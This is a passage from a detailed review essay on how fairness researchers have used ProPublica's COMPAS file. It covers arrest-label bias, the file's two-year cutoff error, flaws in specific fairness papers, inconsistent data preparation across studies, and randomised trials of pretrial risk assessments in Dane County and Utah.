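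The researchers linked 1,916 assessments of the public defender's clients from 2016 and 2017 to court outcomes. Their code reproduced the tool's recommendation in 97.4% of cases, and they ran it again with only the charges that led to a conviction. The booking charges had made the recommendation stricter in 27.4% of the settled cases. In 29.4% of cases, people were booked on charges serious enough to trigger the strictest recommendation automatically, and in 8.7% they were convicted of such charges.

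A conviction is an imperfect test of whether a charge was fair. The study by Lum and colleagues may overstate the problem of unfair charges, because a guilty person may be acquitted and some defendants pleaded guilty in a different case as part of a deal covering both. It may also understate the problem, because people held in jail are more likely to plead guilty, sometimes to charges that would otherwise have failed. Lum and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their data came from a single city's public defender's office, where Boudin worked.

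The results by race show how a metric can miss a disparity. Unsupported charges triggered the automatic override for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, yet the final recommendation became stricter for about 27% of each group. Black defendants more often had one of the two strictest recommendations before anyone considered the charges, so there was less room for the charges to make their recommendations stricter. A fairness metric computed on the final recommendation would show almost no difference, although judges also saw the overrides on the form.

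### Recorded race

Lum and colleagues found that race was recorded inconsistently in the same San Francisco court data, so they compared only Black and non-Black defendants. ProPublica used the race recorded by the Broward sheriff's office, whose categories were Black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, with 343 people marked "Other".

Broward County's racial categories do not match those in other crime data. The county treats Hispanic as a race, whereas the police reports that Fogliato and colleagues used classify almost all Hispanic people as white. The same person could therefore belong to different groups in the two datasets, and a gap between Black and white people would mean something different in each.

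Random errors in recorded race make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool flags 50% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size, and officials record one person in ten from each group as a member of the other. The recorded groups then have flag rates of 48% and 32%, so a gap of 20 points appears as 16. If officials misclassify people more often in some neighbourhoods or for some charges, the errors could make the gap look larger or smaller.

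### People without an outcome

Data on re-arrest before trial exist only for people whom a judge released, because people in jail cannot be arrested on the street. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

Suppose 200 defendants have the same age, record and charge. The judge releases the 100 who have a relative in court to vouch for them, and 20 of them are arrested again. If the judge had released the other 100 too, 50 of them would have been arrested again. The true rate for all 200 is 35%, but a model trained on the released defendants estimates 20%, because the data do not record whether a relative came to court. If judges are stricter with one racial group, the size of this error will differ by race.

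Broward County used COMPAS scores to decide whom to release, so a high score could keep someone in jail and prevent the arrest it predicted. This effect is probably smaller in ProPublica's dataset than in data that stop at trial, because ProPublica followed people after they left jail and tried to count only time spent free.

It reconstructed that time from the sheriff's jail records and the state's prison records. Its published method mentions no data on judges' release decisions. A stay in jail could mean that a judge refused release or that the defendant couldn't pay a money bond, and a researcher studying release decisions would need to know which.

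### How ProPublica built the file

ProPublica combined records from several sources, and each link between them could introduce errors. It downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the sheriff's scores by name and date of birth, as Florida State University researchers had done when they tested COMPAS in the county in 2010. To identify the case that had led to each score, ProPublica accepted any case with an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment, and it dropped people for whom it found none.

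Errors in names and birth dates matched some people to someone else's criminal history. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found 15 errors, a rate of 3.75% with a margin of 1.8 points either way. At that rate, about 79 of the 2,112 people in Kher and colleagues' test set would have a wrong match. Not every wrong match changes a label, but 79 is about five times the 15-person difference between their logistic regression and their random forest.

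ProPublica counted a new crime only if it led to a jail booking. This was its own reading of Northpointe's definition, which covered any arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. ProPublica's court records came from Broward County, so it would generally have missed a new case in a neighbouring county.

The file also lacks most of what COMPAS uses. The questionnaire has more than 130 questions, including "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the file for a case study and lists its contents as the COMPAS score, race, sex, age, prior counts and the degree of the charge. Researchers can use these data to compare scores with later arrests, as ProPublica did. But if two people with the same age and record have different scores, nobody can tell from the file whether race or their questionnaire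 answers caused the difference.

The two-year follow-up doesn't fit the bail decision well either. A judge at a bail hearing has to consider what may happen before the case ends, but Bao and colleagues point out that the follow-up also includes arrests made after that.

### The two-year cutoff error

The most serious known mistake in ProPublica's file is that it includes some people who had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica collected court records up to 1 April 2016, so a two-year study should leave out anyone scored after 1 April 2014. ProPublica left these people out if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one.

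In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein found the mistake by counting people by the date of their score. Among people scored after the cutoff, the file contained 998 with a new arrest and none without one. Removing them reduced the file from 7,214 people to 6,216. The table shows the effect, again counting medium and high scores as a flag. The last row follows from the re-arrest rates.

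| Statistic | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Precision (flagged people with a new arrest) | 61% | 52% |
| Unflagged people without a new arrest | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The false positive rate does not change, because it counts only people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998 people removed and 63% of the others with a new arrest. Precision falls because the correction removes 623 correct flags and no wrong ones.

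ProPublica's main finding therefore holds, because the false positive rates for Black and white defendants also stay the same. Northpointe's defence is affected more because it relied on precision, which falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. This widens the gap from four points to six. Northpointe had used ProPublica's data in its reply without noticing the mistake.

The last row of the table matters most to methods papers. COMPAS's accuracy is nearly the same in both files, but it beats flagging nobody by more than ten points in ProPublica's file and by only two points in the corrected file. A paper that reports accuracy on the original file therefore makes prediction look much more useful than it is. The uncorrected data is still in use. The 5,278 defendants in Kher and colleagues' study are the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white people in a subset that ProPublica published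 in 2016, and 47.1% of the study's test set had a new arrest.

The simple correction leaves a smaller imbalance. Someone who was scored in June 2013, spent a year in prison and was not arrested again had only 22 months of freedom by April 2016, so ProPublica excluded that person. It would have kept the same person if they had been arrested again. Barenstein reports that an earlier cutoff, which allows for time in custody, does not change the findings. He also thinks Northpointe is unlikely to have made a similar mistake when it developed COMPAS, although the company has not published the data it used.

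### When lower accuracy is not a loss

A fairness method that lowers accuracy may do no harm if the label is biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make this argument against the common view that fairer risk scores lead to more crime. They trained a series of models on ProPublica's data, each with a smaller demographic parity gap than the last. Between the most accurate model and the one with the smallest gap, accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else. They argue that accuracy here means agreement with arrest records, whereas a judge is supposed to be concerned with violent crime.

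Groups C and D show that the logic is sound. Measured against the record, the model that finds every reoffender is ten points less accurate than flagging nobody, but this loss does the public no harm. The example assumes, though, that both groups reoffend at the same rate. If the true rates differed, a model with equal flag rates would make real mistakes, and researchers cannot tell from the record alone which case applies. The measured loss may therefore be harmless, but to show that it is, a researcher would need to know the size and direction of the label bias.

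Cofone and Khern-am-nuai believe the evidence points to excess arrests of Black people, including for violent crime. Their case is strongest for drugs. For violence, they cite a study by Lantz and Wenger as estimating that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offence. But Fogliato and colleagues say the same study found that incidents with a Black offender were less likely to lead to an arrest overall, and that Black offenders were only slightly more likely to be arrested than white people they had offended with.

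The error counts in the article are also hard to interpret. On the corrected file, imposing demographic parity raised false positives among Black people from 107 to 250 and cut false negatives from 63 to 2. The article defines a false positive as a person wrongly classified as high risk, so the fairer model would flag many more harmless people. Later it describes additional false positives as future criminals whom a fair model would release, which is the opposite consequence for defendants.

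ProPublica collected its file to audit COMPAS after the tool was built, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai repeatedly call it the "training dataset" of COMPAS, meaning the data Northpointe used to build the tool. ProPublica asked a Florida county sheriff for scores that COMPAS had already produced in 2013 and 2014, and Northpointe had published a study of the tool's predictive power in 2009. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also write elsewhere in the article that COMPAS was trained on arrests across the United States, which cannot describe records from one county.

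The argument about accuracy does not depend on this mistake, because Northpointe's 2009 study also used arrests as its outcome. But the article's other main claim, that AI models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data, does depend on it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared how often Black people and everyone else received a favourable result, and found a ratio of 0.48 in the "original dataset" and 0.37 in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on it. The outcome in that dataset was the COMPAS score, with six or more counted as high risk. The ratio of 0.48 therefore describes COMPAS's own ratings, and 0.37 describes a model trained to imitate them. The comparison shows that the imitation was more unequal than COMPAS, but provides no evidence about whether COMPAS amplified a bias in the data that Northpointe used to build it.

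## How context is lost between the records and the experiment

Decontextualisation is a lack of knowledge about the origin and use of records, and it can mislead researchers even when every record is right. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai were wrong about where ProPublica's file came from, and they could have made the same mistake with a flawless copy. The errors that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* exposed are a different problem, because anyone who finds the wrong records can remove them.

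### Abstraction and its traps

Every model leaves something out. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call abstraction essential to computer science and to machine learning in particular. A method for sorting cases into two classes works the same way whether the label is a new arrest, a loan default or a bad hire, which is how one field can serve so many others. The five authors include Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the 2018 comparison of fairness algorithms, and they describe most individual fairness papers as excellent on their own terms. They object that the field draws its boundary too tightly, around a model with its inputs and outputs, and then calls whatever is inside "fair". They name five traps:

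- The *framing trap* is modelling only part of the system in which fairness matters. A tool may come with a guarantee of a small racial gap at certain cut-offs, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time.
- The *portability trap* is reusing a solution in a social setting for which nobody designed it.
- The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Law also looks at procedure: firing someone because of race is illegal, even if the same person could lawfully have lost the job for another reason.
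- The *ripple effect trap* is ignoring how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, such as judges who defer to a score because it looks rigorous.
- The *solutionism trap* is never considering that the best answer may involve no technology.

The portability trap matters most for the ProPublica file, because programmers learn early that code is better if it runs anywhere. Bao and colleagues similarly argue that courts cannot swap in a fairer model the way a programmer swaps in a faster sorting routine. Even two court systems may differ too much for a tool to transfer well. Selbst and colleagues argue that statistical techniques for moving a model between settings help only in part, because they represent a new setting merely as a change in how often features and labels occur together. Such a technique can account for a county having more burglaries, but not for a high score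 there leading to a training course instead of detention.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that researchers include at least one social element, such as an institution or a regulation, along with the technical ones. They don't want researchers to model everything, because that would destroy the benefits of abstraction. To decide which element a paper needs, a researcher can ask whether knowing an omitted fact would change the conclusion. Elzayn and Goldin's equation holds for any labels, so no fact about Broward County's police could change it. But a claim that an algorithm would keep more harmless people out of jail depends on many such facts.

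*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes that all sides of the 2016 COMPAS dispute argued about the tool's inputs, outputs and structure but left out its place in decisions about bail, sentencing or supervision. The arithmetic showing that the fairness metrics conflict holds without that context, but a sound choice between them depends on it.

Researchers cannot use the test to judge the importance of facts they have never heard of, so someone who knows the courts has to be involved.

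### When the "positive" label is bad news

The "positive" label in a hiring dataset usually means getting the job, but in ProPublica's file it means a new arrest. Bao and colleagues report that some papers, because high risk is the positive label, treat it as the outcome a defendant would want. The evidence is one reviewer's observation, so nobody knows how common the mistake is, but its effects are easy to calculate.

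The mistake does the most damage with *equality of opportunity*, a looser version of equalised odds. It requires that, among people who deserve the favourable outcome, the same share of each group receives it. The table applies this rule to the earlier groups A and B, where the tool flagged 500 and 300 people out of 1,000, under both readings of "favourable".

| Outcome treated as favourable | People who deserve it | Share who get it, group A | Share who get it, group B |
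|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Those with a new arrest | 60% | 60% |
| Low risk | Those without a new arrest | 60% | 83% |

With the labels reversed, the tool appears perfectly fair. When the labels are read correctly, it wrongly flags people in group A more than twice as often. Under both readings, equalised odds would be violated, because it constrains both error rates, and the demographic parity gap is 20 points.

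Ratios are more sensitive to which outcome is coded as favourable. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that compares groups' selection rates and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Suppose a fairness method raises the disadvantaged group's share of favourable outcomes until the ratio reaches 80%. If "high risk" is coded as favourable, group B looks disadvantaged because its members are flagged less often, and the method flags 100 more of them. If "low risk" is coded as favourable, the method removes the flags from 60 people in group A. The coding therefore determines whether more or fewer people face detention.

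The 80% rule has itself been taken out of its legal context. In employment law, as Selbst and colleagues point out, it is only the first step of an inquiry, and the employer can then show that a test was necessary for the job. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, build eight fairness metrics on the ratio alone and apply them to census, credit, medical and COMPAS data. Four of the metrics divide an average for the "unprivileged" group by the same average for the "privileged" one. The other four match similar individuals across the groups and average the ratios of their predictions. The training procedure rewards larger ratios. The general formula uses the predicted probability of the "favorable" class, coded 1, but in the COMPAS data 1 stands for recidivism.

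As described, with Black defendants as the unprivileged group, this procedure would reward a model for rating them as riskier. The actual calculation was probably different, because Black defendants' higher risk ratings should give a ratio above 1, and the reported ratios for the ordinary model start between 0.55 and 0.64. It must have reversed the label or the groups, or divided the smaller average by the larger, but the description of the data doesn't make clear which.

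The ordinary model's accuracy raises a further doubt. It is right 96.64% of the time, against 67% for the best of Kher and colleagues' classifiers on a subset of the same records. An accuracy of 96.64% would also imply an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) achieved 0.75 on the Broward data, and Bao and colleagues report that risk assessment researchers consider anything above 0.65 reasonable for use. Someone familiar with risk assessment would have questioned the 96.64%. Either the features contained the answer or the label was something easier to predict than a new arrest, such as the COMPAS rating. Rahman and colleagues describe the label in one place as a prediction of recidivism and in another as whether the person will re-offend.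 If the label was the rating, their curves show how much agreement with COMPAS falls as the model is made fairer, and don't measure how well it predicts crime.

A high-risk label can sometimes help the person who receives it. Rahman and colleagues imagine three parties choosing among their metrics. Public safety advocates want to detain dangerous people accurately, civil rights organisations want no group to bear more of the penalties, and social workers want people who will re-offend to have equal access to job training, housing and mental health care. For the social workers a flag is a benefit, so the right formula is equality of opportunity with "high risk" as the favourable outcome. Whether "high risk" is favourable depends on what the agency does with the score, so it cannot be determined from a dataset.

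Some methods papers handle this well. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) suggests equalising false positive rates in pretrial decisions, because jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. For lending, it suggests equalising false negative rates, so that banks don't refuse deserving applicants from one group more often than another. It also advises using metrics based on error rates only where reliable ground truth exists, which makes them doubtful for arrest records.

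### Bail that people cannot pay

Bao and colleagues' other example is *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), which defines a group's "benefit" as the share of its members who receive a good outcome. For recidivism prediction, the paper's example is the share of defendants who will not re-offend and who are "getting bail". Bao and colleagues object that many defendants cannot afford bail. A judge who sets a money bond has granted bail, but a defendant without the money waits for trial in jail.

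Ignoring whether people can pay bail can change a conclusion about parity. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would not re-offend, and a model recommends bail for 70 in each. The model satisfies equal benefits, but if 60 of the 70 can pay in one group and 35 in the other, 25 more people go home from the first group.

The paper's main proposal holds up better. Zafar and colleagues argue that enforcing parity can reduce one group's good outcomes without helping the other. Their alternative, *preferred impact*, requires only that each group do at least as well as it would under a model that enforces parity. If the new model raises the second group's bail recommendations from 70 to 80, and half of those recommended for bail can pay in either case, releases rise from 35 to 40 and the group is still better off. Because the comparison is between two models for the same people, their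 poverty mostly affects both results equally. The comparison could fail if the new model recommended bail for a different and poorer set of people.

"Getting bail" could also be read charitably as shorthand for release, in which case the mathematics would be unaffected and only the wording of one example would be wrong. But a court that adopted the method would need to know which meaning was intended, and this can't be determined from ProPublica's file because it doesn't record what judges decided.

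### Arrested people as parole candidates

In a more recent paper, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (November 2026) deliberately changed the setting. They tested whether people make fairer decisions when a chart warns them that an AI adviser may be biased. They recruited 48 non-experts in the United States, half of them Black and half white. Each participant read profiles of "parole candidates", convicted people eligible for early release from prison, and chose to grant or deny parole.

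The profiles came from the ProPublica file, which covers people scored before trial, not prisoners seeking early release. Daish and colleagues changed the setting because earlier experiments had asked people to predict re-offending, and they wanted to study decisions rather than predictions. They also thought the new setting would make the task more realistic, citing a report that judges use risk predictions in parole cases.

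The second reason shows that risk scores play a part in parole, but an arrest record is still different from a parole file. A charge at booking may never lead to a conviction, as the San Francisco study showed. The label would also mean something different for people on parole, because Bao and colleagues note that parole officers may watch them closely and that breaking the supervision rules can send them back to prison, where no new arrest can occur. Daish and colleagues list the simulated AI, the lay participants and the single type of decision among their study's limitations, but not this mismatch. They did consider context when they restricted the study to people born and living in the United States, after pilot tests showed that others had trouble with the descriptions of crimes.

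Whether the mismatch matters depends on the conclusion. A finding about how lay people treat profiles that differ in race would still hold, since invented profiles would work just as well for that purpose. The claims about correct decisions are weaker. To break the link between race and criminal history, the researchers copied each history to every combination of race and sex, drew a new name and age, and kept the original outcome. In their illustration, a 39-year-old white woman with a battery charge and no new arrest becomes a white man of 24, a Black woman of 54 and a Black man of 31, all still with no new arrest. Nobody knows what such people would have done, so a participant's "accuracy" on these profiles is agreement with somebody else's outcome. Daish and colleagues plan to publish the altered records as a "fair" COMPAS dataset, so other researchers may end up using the invented outcomes.

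The main result also has a statistical problem that knowledge of parole would not fix. The researchers measured each participant's gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates as an absolute difference. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with AI advice and 32 with advice and a chart. With fewer decisions, the gap is larger on average by chance, even for someone who treats everybody alike. The last column shows the average gap for a participant who is right 60% of the time about both races, close to the accuracy in all three conditions.

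| Condition | Decisions per race | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 | 27 |
| With AI advice | 8 | 16.7 | 19 |
| With advice and chart | 16 | 11.1 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers had an insignificant effect. But chance alone would produce a decline of about the size they report, so the experiment is poor evidence that the charts reduced racial bias.

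### How papers prepare the ProPublica file

The best evidence about the field as a whole comes from Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. They examined 142 fairness papers published between 2014 and June 2021, which used 36 datasets in 280 combinations of paper and dataset. For each combination, they searched the paper, its appendices and any published code for how the researchers had turned the published file into a training table.

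The ProPublica file appeared in 69 papers. Simson and colleagues could work out how the researchers had handled race in 59 of them:

| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all the data as published | 1 |
| **Total** | **59** |

Of the 59 papers, 53 ended up with only two racial groups, most often by keeping Black and white defendants and discarding everyone else. The papers handled racial groups in eight different ways. One paper kept every group, and no other paper kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

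A paper can reasonably leave out a group if it studies only the disparity between Black and white defendants, or if the group is too small for a fairness metric to mean much, like the seven Asian defendants in Narla's test set. But a paper that drops Hispanic defendants cannot support a claim that its algorithm makes risk scores fair across race, because it has no result for them. If a paper merges groups and compares Black defendants with everyone else, the gap it reports depends partly on how many Hispanic and white people the county arrested. Simson and colleagues found that few papers described such choices and fewer justified them.

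Method designers defend using two groups on the grounds that it keeps the notation simple and a new method has to start somewhere. In 2016, Zafar and colleagues assumed two groups "for ease of exposition" and added that their setup extends easily to more. Mathematically, this is often true, because a limit on the gap between two groups becomes a set of limits, one for each pair. But the added groups are usually smaller, which can make results unstable. Simson and colleagues concede that this problem has no easy solution. They ask authors to state whether a method works beyond two groups, and they want fairness measures to include estimates of their uncertainty.

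If reducing race to two groups were only a first step, later papers should have gone further. Simson and colleagues found the same datasets still in common use in papers from two 2023 conferences, including eight uses of COMPAS. They checked only which datasets and protected attributes those papers used and did not repeat their analysis of how researchers recoded race or documented their work, so it is unclear from this check whether the practice has changed. Recent examples suggest that it persists, as Rahman and colleagues reduced race to two groups in December 2025 and Kher and colleagues did so in October 2026.

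### What the papers leave unrecorded

The same survey measured how much a reader can learn about an experiment. Of the 280 combinations, 262 involved a prediction task. In 41 of these (16%), Simson and colleagues could not determine what the model was predicting, and in 23 (9%) they could not determine the protected attribute. Another 98 combinations gave too little information about the features, and 34 more left an informed reader to guess them, together half of the total. Source code for the analysis was available for 108 of the 280.

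Documentation alone doesn't restore context. Of 22 papers that used a well-known German credit dataset, ten reported taking each person's sex from a column that does not contain it. Simson and colleagues could identify the error because those papers reported what they did.

Some choices about the data are made before a machine learning researcher opens a file. Bao and colleagues give two examples from criminal records: whether to count old convictions for conduct that is now legal, and whether a missed court date should stop counting after some years. These choices determine how long a person's past affects their score, though they look like routine data cleaning.

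### Same dataset, different winner

Simson and colleagues ran an experiment on the Bank Marketing dataset to see whether unrecorded choices affect results. The dataset describes telephone calls from a Portuguese bank and contains no criminal justice records. The task is to predict which customers will open a term deposit.

Nine papers in the survey had used it, in seven different ways. The papers differed in which of two versions of the file they used, whether they treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and which of three rules they used to divide age into two groups. Simson and colleagues recreated all seven setups, trained the same 13 kinds of model in each, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They ranked the models by predictive performance and separately by equalised odds, then compared the rankings between setups using rank correlation, where 1 means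 the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

Rankings by performance largely agreed across setups, with a mean correlation of 0.747, but rankings by fairness were almost uncorrelated, with a mean of 0.04. The model that came second for fairness in one setup came second from last in another. Fairness rankings were also unstable when the researchers replaced ordinary models with the fairness algorithms from Friedler and colleagues' 2018 comparison. Rankings by demographic parity were steadier than those by equalised odds, probably because demographic parity uses every customer, while the researchers' version of equalised odds uses only those who opened a deposit.

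Part of the disagreement behind the 0.04 figure arises because several setups measure fairness between different groups. The fairest model for older and younger customers need not be the fairest for married and single ones. A careful reader could tell these setups apart if the papers stated which groups they compare. The rest of the disagreement comes from choices that look minor, such as where to divide the ages.

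The numbers from Simson and colleagues' ranking experiment can't be assumed to hold for Broward County. The experiment used a bank's customer list rather than the ProPublica file, and race in that file may behave quite differently from age in the bank's data. But data preparation also varies across the COMPAS papers, which used eight treatments of race and several versions of the file. When two of them name different algorithms as the fairest on COMPAS, a reader has to rule out a difference in preparation before attributing the disagreement to the algorithms. Ten of the 69 papers don't publish enough information about race for a reader to do that.

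## From a risk score to a decision in court

Even if a model trained on carefully prepared Broward County records satisfied the court's preferred fairness metric, the court wouldn't know whether to use it. Judges decide who is released, so a score matters only if it changes their decisions. The court would need to compare how many people would be in jail, how many would commit new crimes, and how both burdens would fall across racial groups, with and without the tool. ProPublica's data can't provide this comparison because everyone in it has a COMPAS score.

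Bao and colleagues quote the law professor Megan Stevenson, who thinks it is probably redundant to ask whether a risk tool is biased. She thinks the important question is whether courts that use one end up with more unequal results than they would under the status quo or another alternative. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in a review of research on risk tools and judges in *Man and Machine*, likewise distinguish between how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges receive its advice. Even a tool that predicts better than judges won't change decisions if judges ignore it.

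### How a number becomes a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that covers far more Americans than COMPAS, calculates its scores the same way everywhere. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for new crime and missed court dates, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction then writes its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation. San Francisco's table, for example, has four levels. The table reflects local law, the supervision a county can afford, and the amount of misconduct it will tolerate.

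The label "high risk" has no fixed meaning. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. A fairness result computed at one cut-off may not hold at the cut-off a county chooses, because changing the cut-off changes who gets the label and which mistakes the tool makes.

Counties can also depart from a tool's own rules. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment advise against ever using it to recommend detention. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, adopted the tool in 2015 and recommended detention for people with the highest scores anyway, a practice that a study of the scores alone would have missed.

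Most jurisdictions leave the final decision to the judge, though Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically. Judges have resisted even modest limits on their discretion, such as having to explain in writing why they departed from a recommendation.

### What judges do with the advice

Judges often depart from the recommendations of pretrial risk assessment tools. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes the tools' small effect on money bail and detention to judges frequently ignoring them. Shang's *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (2025) reports that judges in New York City don't follow the recommendations and are inconsistent across races.

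Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases increased only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Alex Albright also studied Kentucky, asking whether judges respond to a prediction or to the recommendation attached to it. Most places introduce both at once. Kentucky was already using an algorithm when it added recommendations, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* describes how this sequence let Albright isolate the effect of the recommendations. Unlike a prediction alone, a recommendation tells the judge which action the state considers reasonable, and that may reduce the consequences of being wrong.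 Bao and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Albright among the evidence that judges may depart from predictions more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They add that nobody yet knows how such departures affect overall disparities in detention.

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode it. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the pattern, judges departed from the tool's advice depending on the defendant's age, employment and marital status, generally to be more lenient, but they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than it advised. The tool's influence also weakened over time. In a simulation in which judges always followed the advice, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and re-offending rose slightly. But the simulation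 assumed that people in prison would have re-offended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning the people they did, the real increase would have been larger.

Across many such studies, the results look better for risk tools, though the evidence is weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2019 meta-analysis by the psychologist Jodi Viljoen and others, which combined 22 studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If half of defendants went to jail before a tool arrived, that ratio would imply about 39% afterwards. The review calls this a small reduction, but an 11-point drop would be large for any county. The greater problem is that Viljoen's team judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Counties often adopt a tool together with other reforms, and a simple before-and-after comparison counts the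 effects of those reforms as effects of the tool.

Lawson et al. (2024) reviewed 21 articles on 13 risk assessment tools and found no strong evidence that the tools add to racial disparities. In a brief on the review, the UMass Law & Psychiatry Program reports that more than a third of the articles found smaller disparities after a tool was introduced, and recommends using the tools.

### Two randomised trials

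Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided the problem of simultaneous reforms by running a randomised trial. A commissioner holds the first hearing after an arrest and chooses between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of hearings. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, which, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), made the assignment essentially random.

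Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the scores influenced commissioners. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, showing the commissioner the score reduced the share who received a signature bond from 58% to 45% and raised the share who received cash bail of $500 or less from 19% to 30%. But they found no significant difference in new criminal activity, which occurred in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% of those without, or in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

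A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small one. An interim analysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used 1,891 cases. With that many cases and a crime rate near 28%, the difference between cases with and without scores is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Commissioners also heard both kinds of case, so something they learned from the scores could have influenced the hearings without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how trial design choices alter the measured effect.

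A newer trial of the same tool covered four counties in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest. Utah judges make the first decision about bail without a hearing. They read the charges, a short sworn account by the arresting officer, any criminal history they look up and, in a random half of cases, the assessment. The table combines the two trials' published figures. "Release" means release without cash bail. Some of these people still stay in jail for other reasons, and some people given cash bail pay it and leave.

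| Share of cases | Dane, no score | Dane, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge ordered release | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The tool recommended release in nearly two-thirds of cases in both places. It was stricter than Dane County's commissioners, who released three-quarters of defendants, and far more lenient than Utah's judges, who released fewer than one in five. In Utah, seeing the assessment raised releases by about five percentage points. In Dane County, it changed which people received signature bonds but not the overall share who did. These effects depend on what local judges do without the tool, so an evaluation of the score alone would have missed them.

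The last row also shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the tool in about 70% of the cases where they had not seen its advice, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who received the assessment followed it, but in the interim data that is the rate for cases where the commissioners did not receive it.

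The extra releases in Utah did not clearly lead to more crime. Imai and colleagues publish arrest rates for each combination of advice and decision. Weighting those rates gives about 16% with a new arrest within two years when judges had no score and 17% when they had one, a gap that chance could easily produce. So the Utah trial offers some evidence that a tool can reduce the use of cash bail with little increase in new arrests, at least where judges are strict to begin with.

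The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before Danser and colleagues reported that it had no effect. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the scores as something commissioners may use but need not follow.

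### Risk is not the same as the effect of bail

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses to explain the null result. The first is that the tool predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that the type of bail changes few defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. The rest would act the same way whatever the commissioner decided, so even perfect predictions could have improved few outcomes.

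Imai and colleagues build their argument on this second problem. A risk score estimates what will happen if a judge releases someone, and says nothing about what cash bail would change. They divide defendants into four types:

- *Safe* people would have no new arrest under either decision.
- *Preventable* cases would have a new arrest after release but not after cash bail.
- *Backlash* cases would have one only after cash bail, for example because a spell in jail cost them a job.
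- *Hopeless* cases, in the paper's unhappy term, would have one either way.

Let p₀ be a person's chance of a new arrest after release and p₁ the chance after cash bail. Let c be the cost of imposing cash bail, measured against the cost of one new arrest, so that c = 0.2 makes bail a fifth as bad as an arrest. In the simplest version of the paper's framework, the two approaches lead to different rules:

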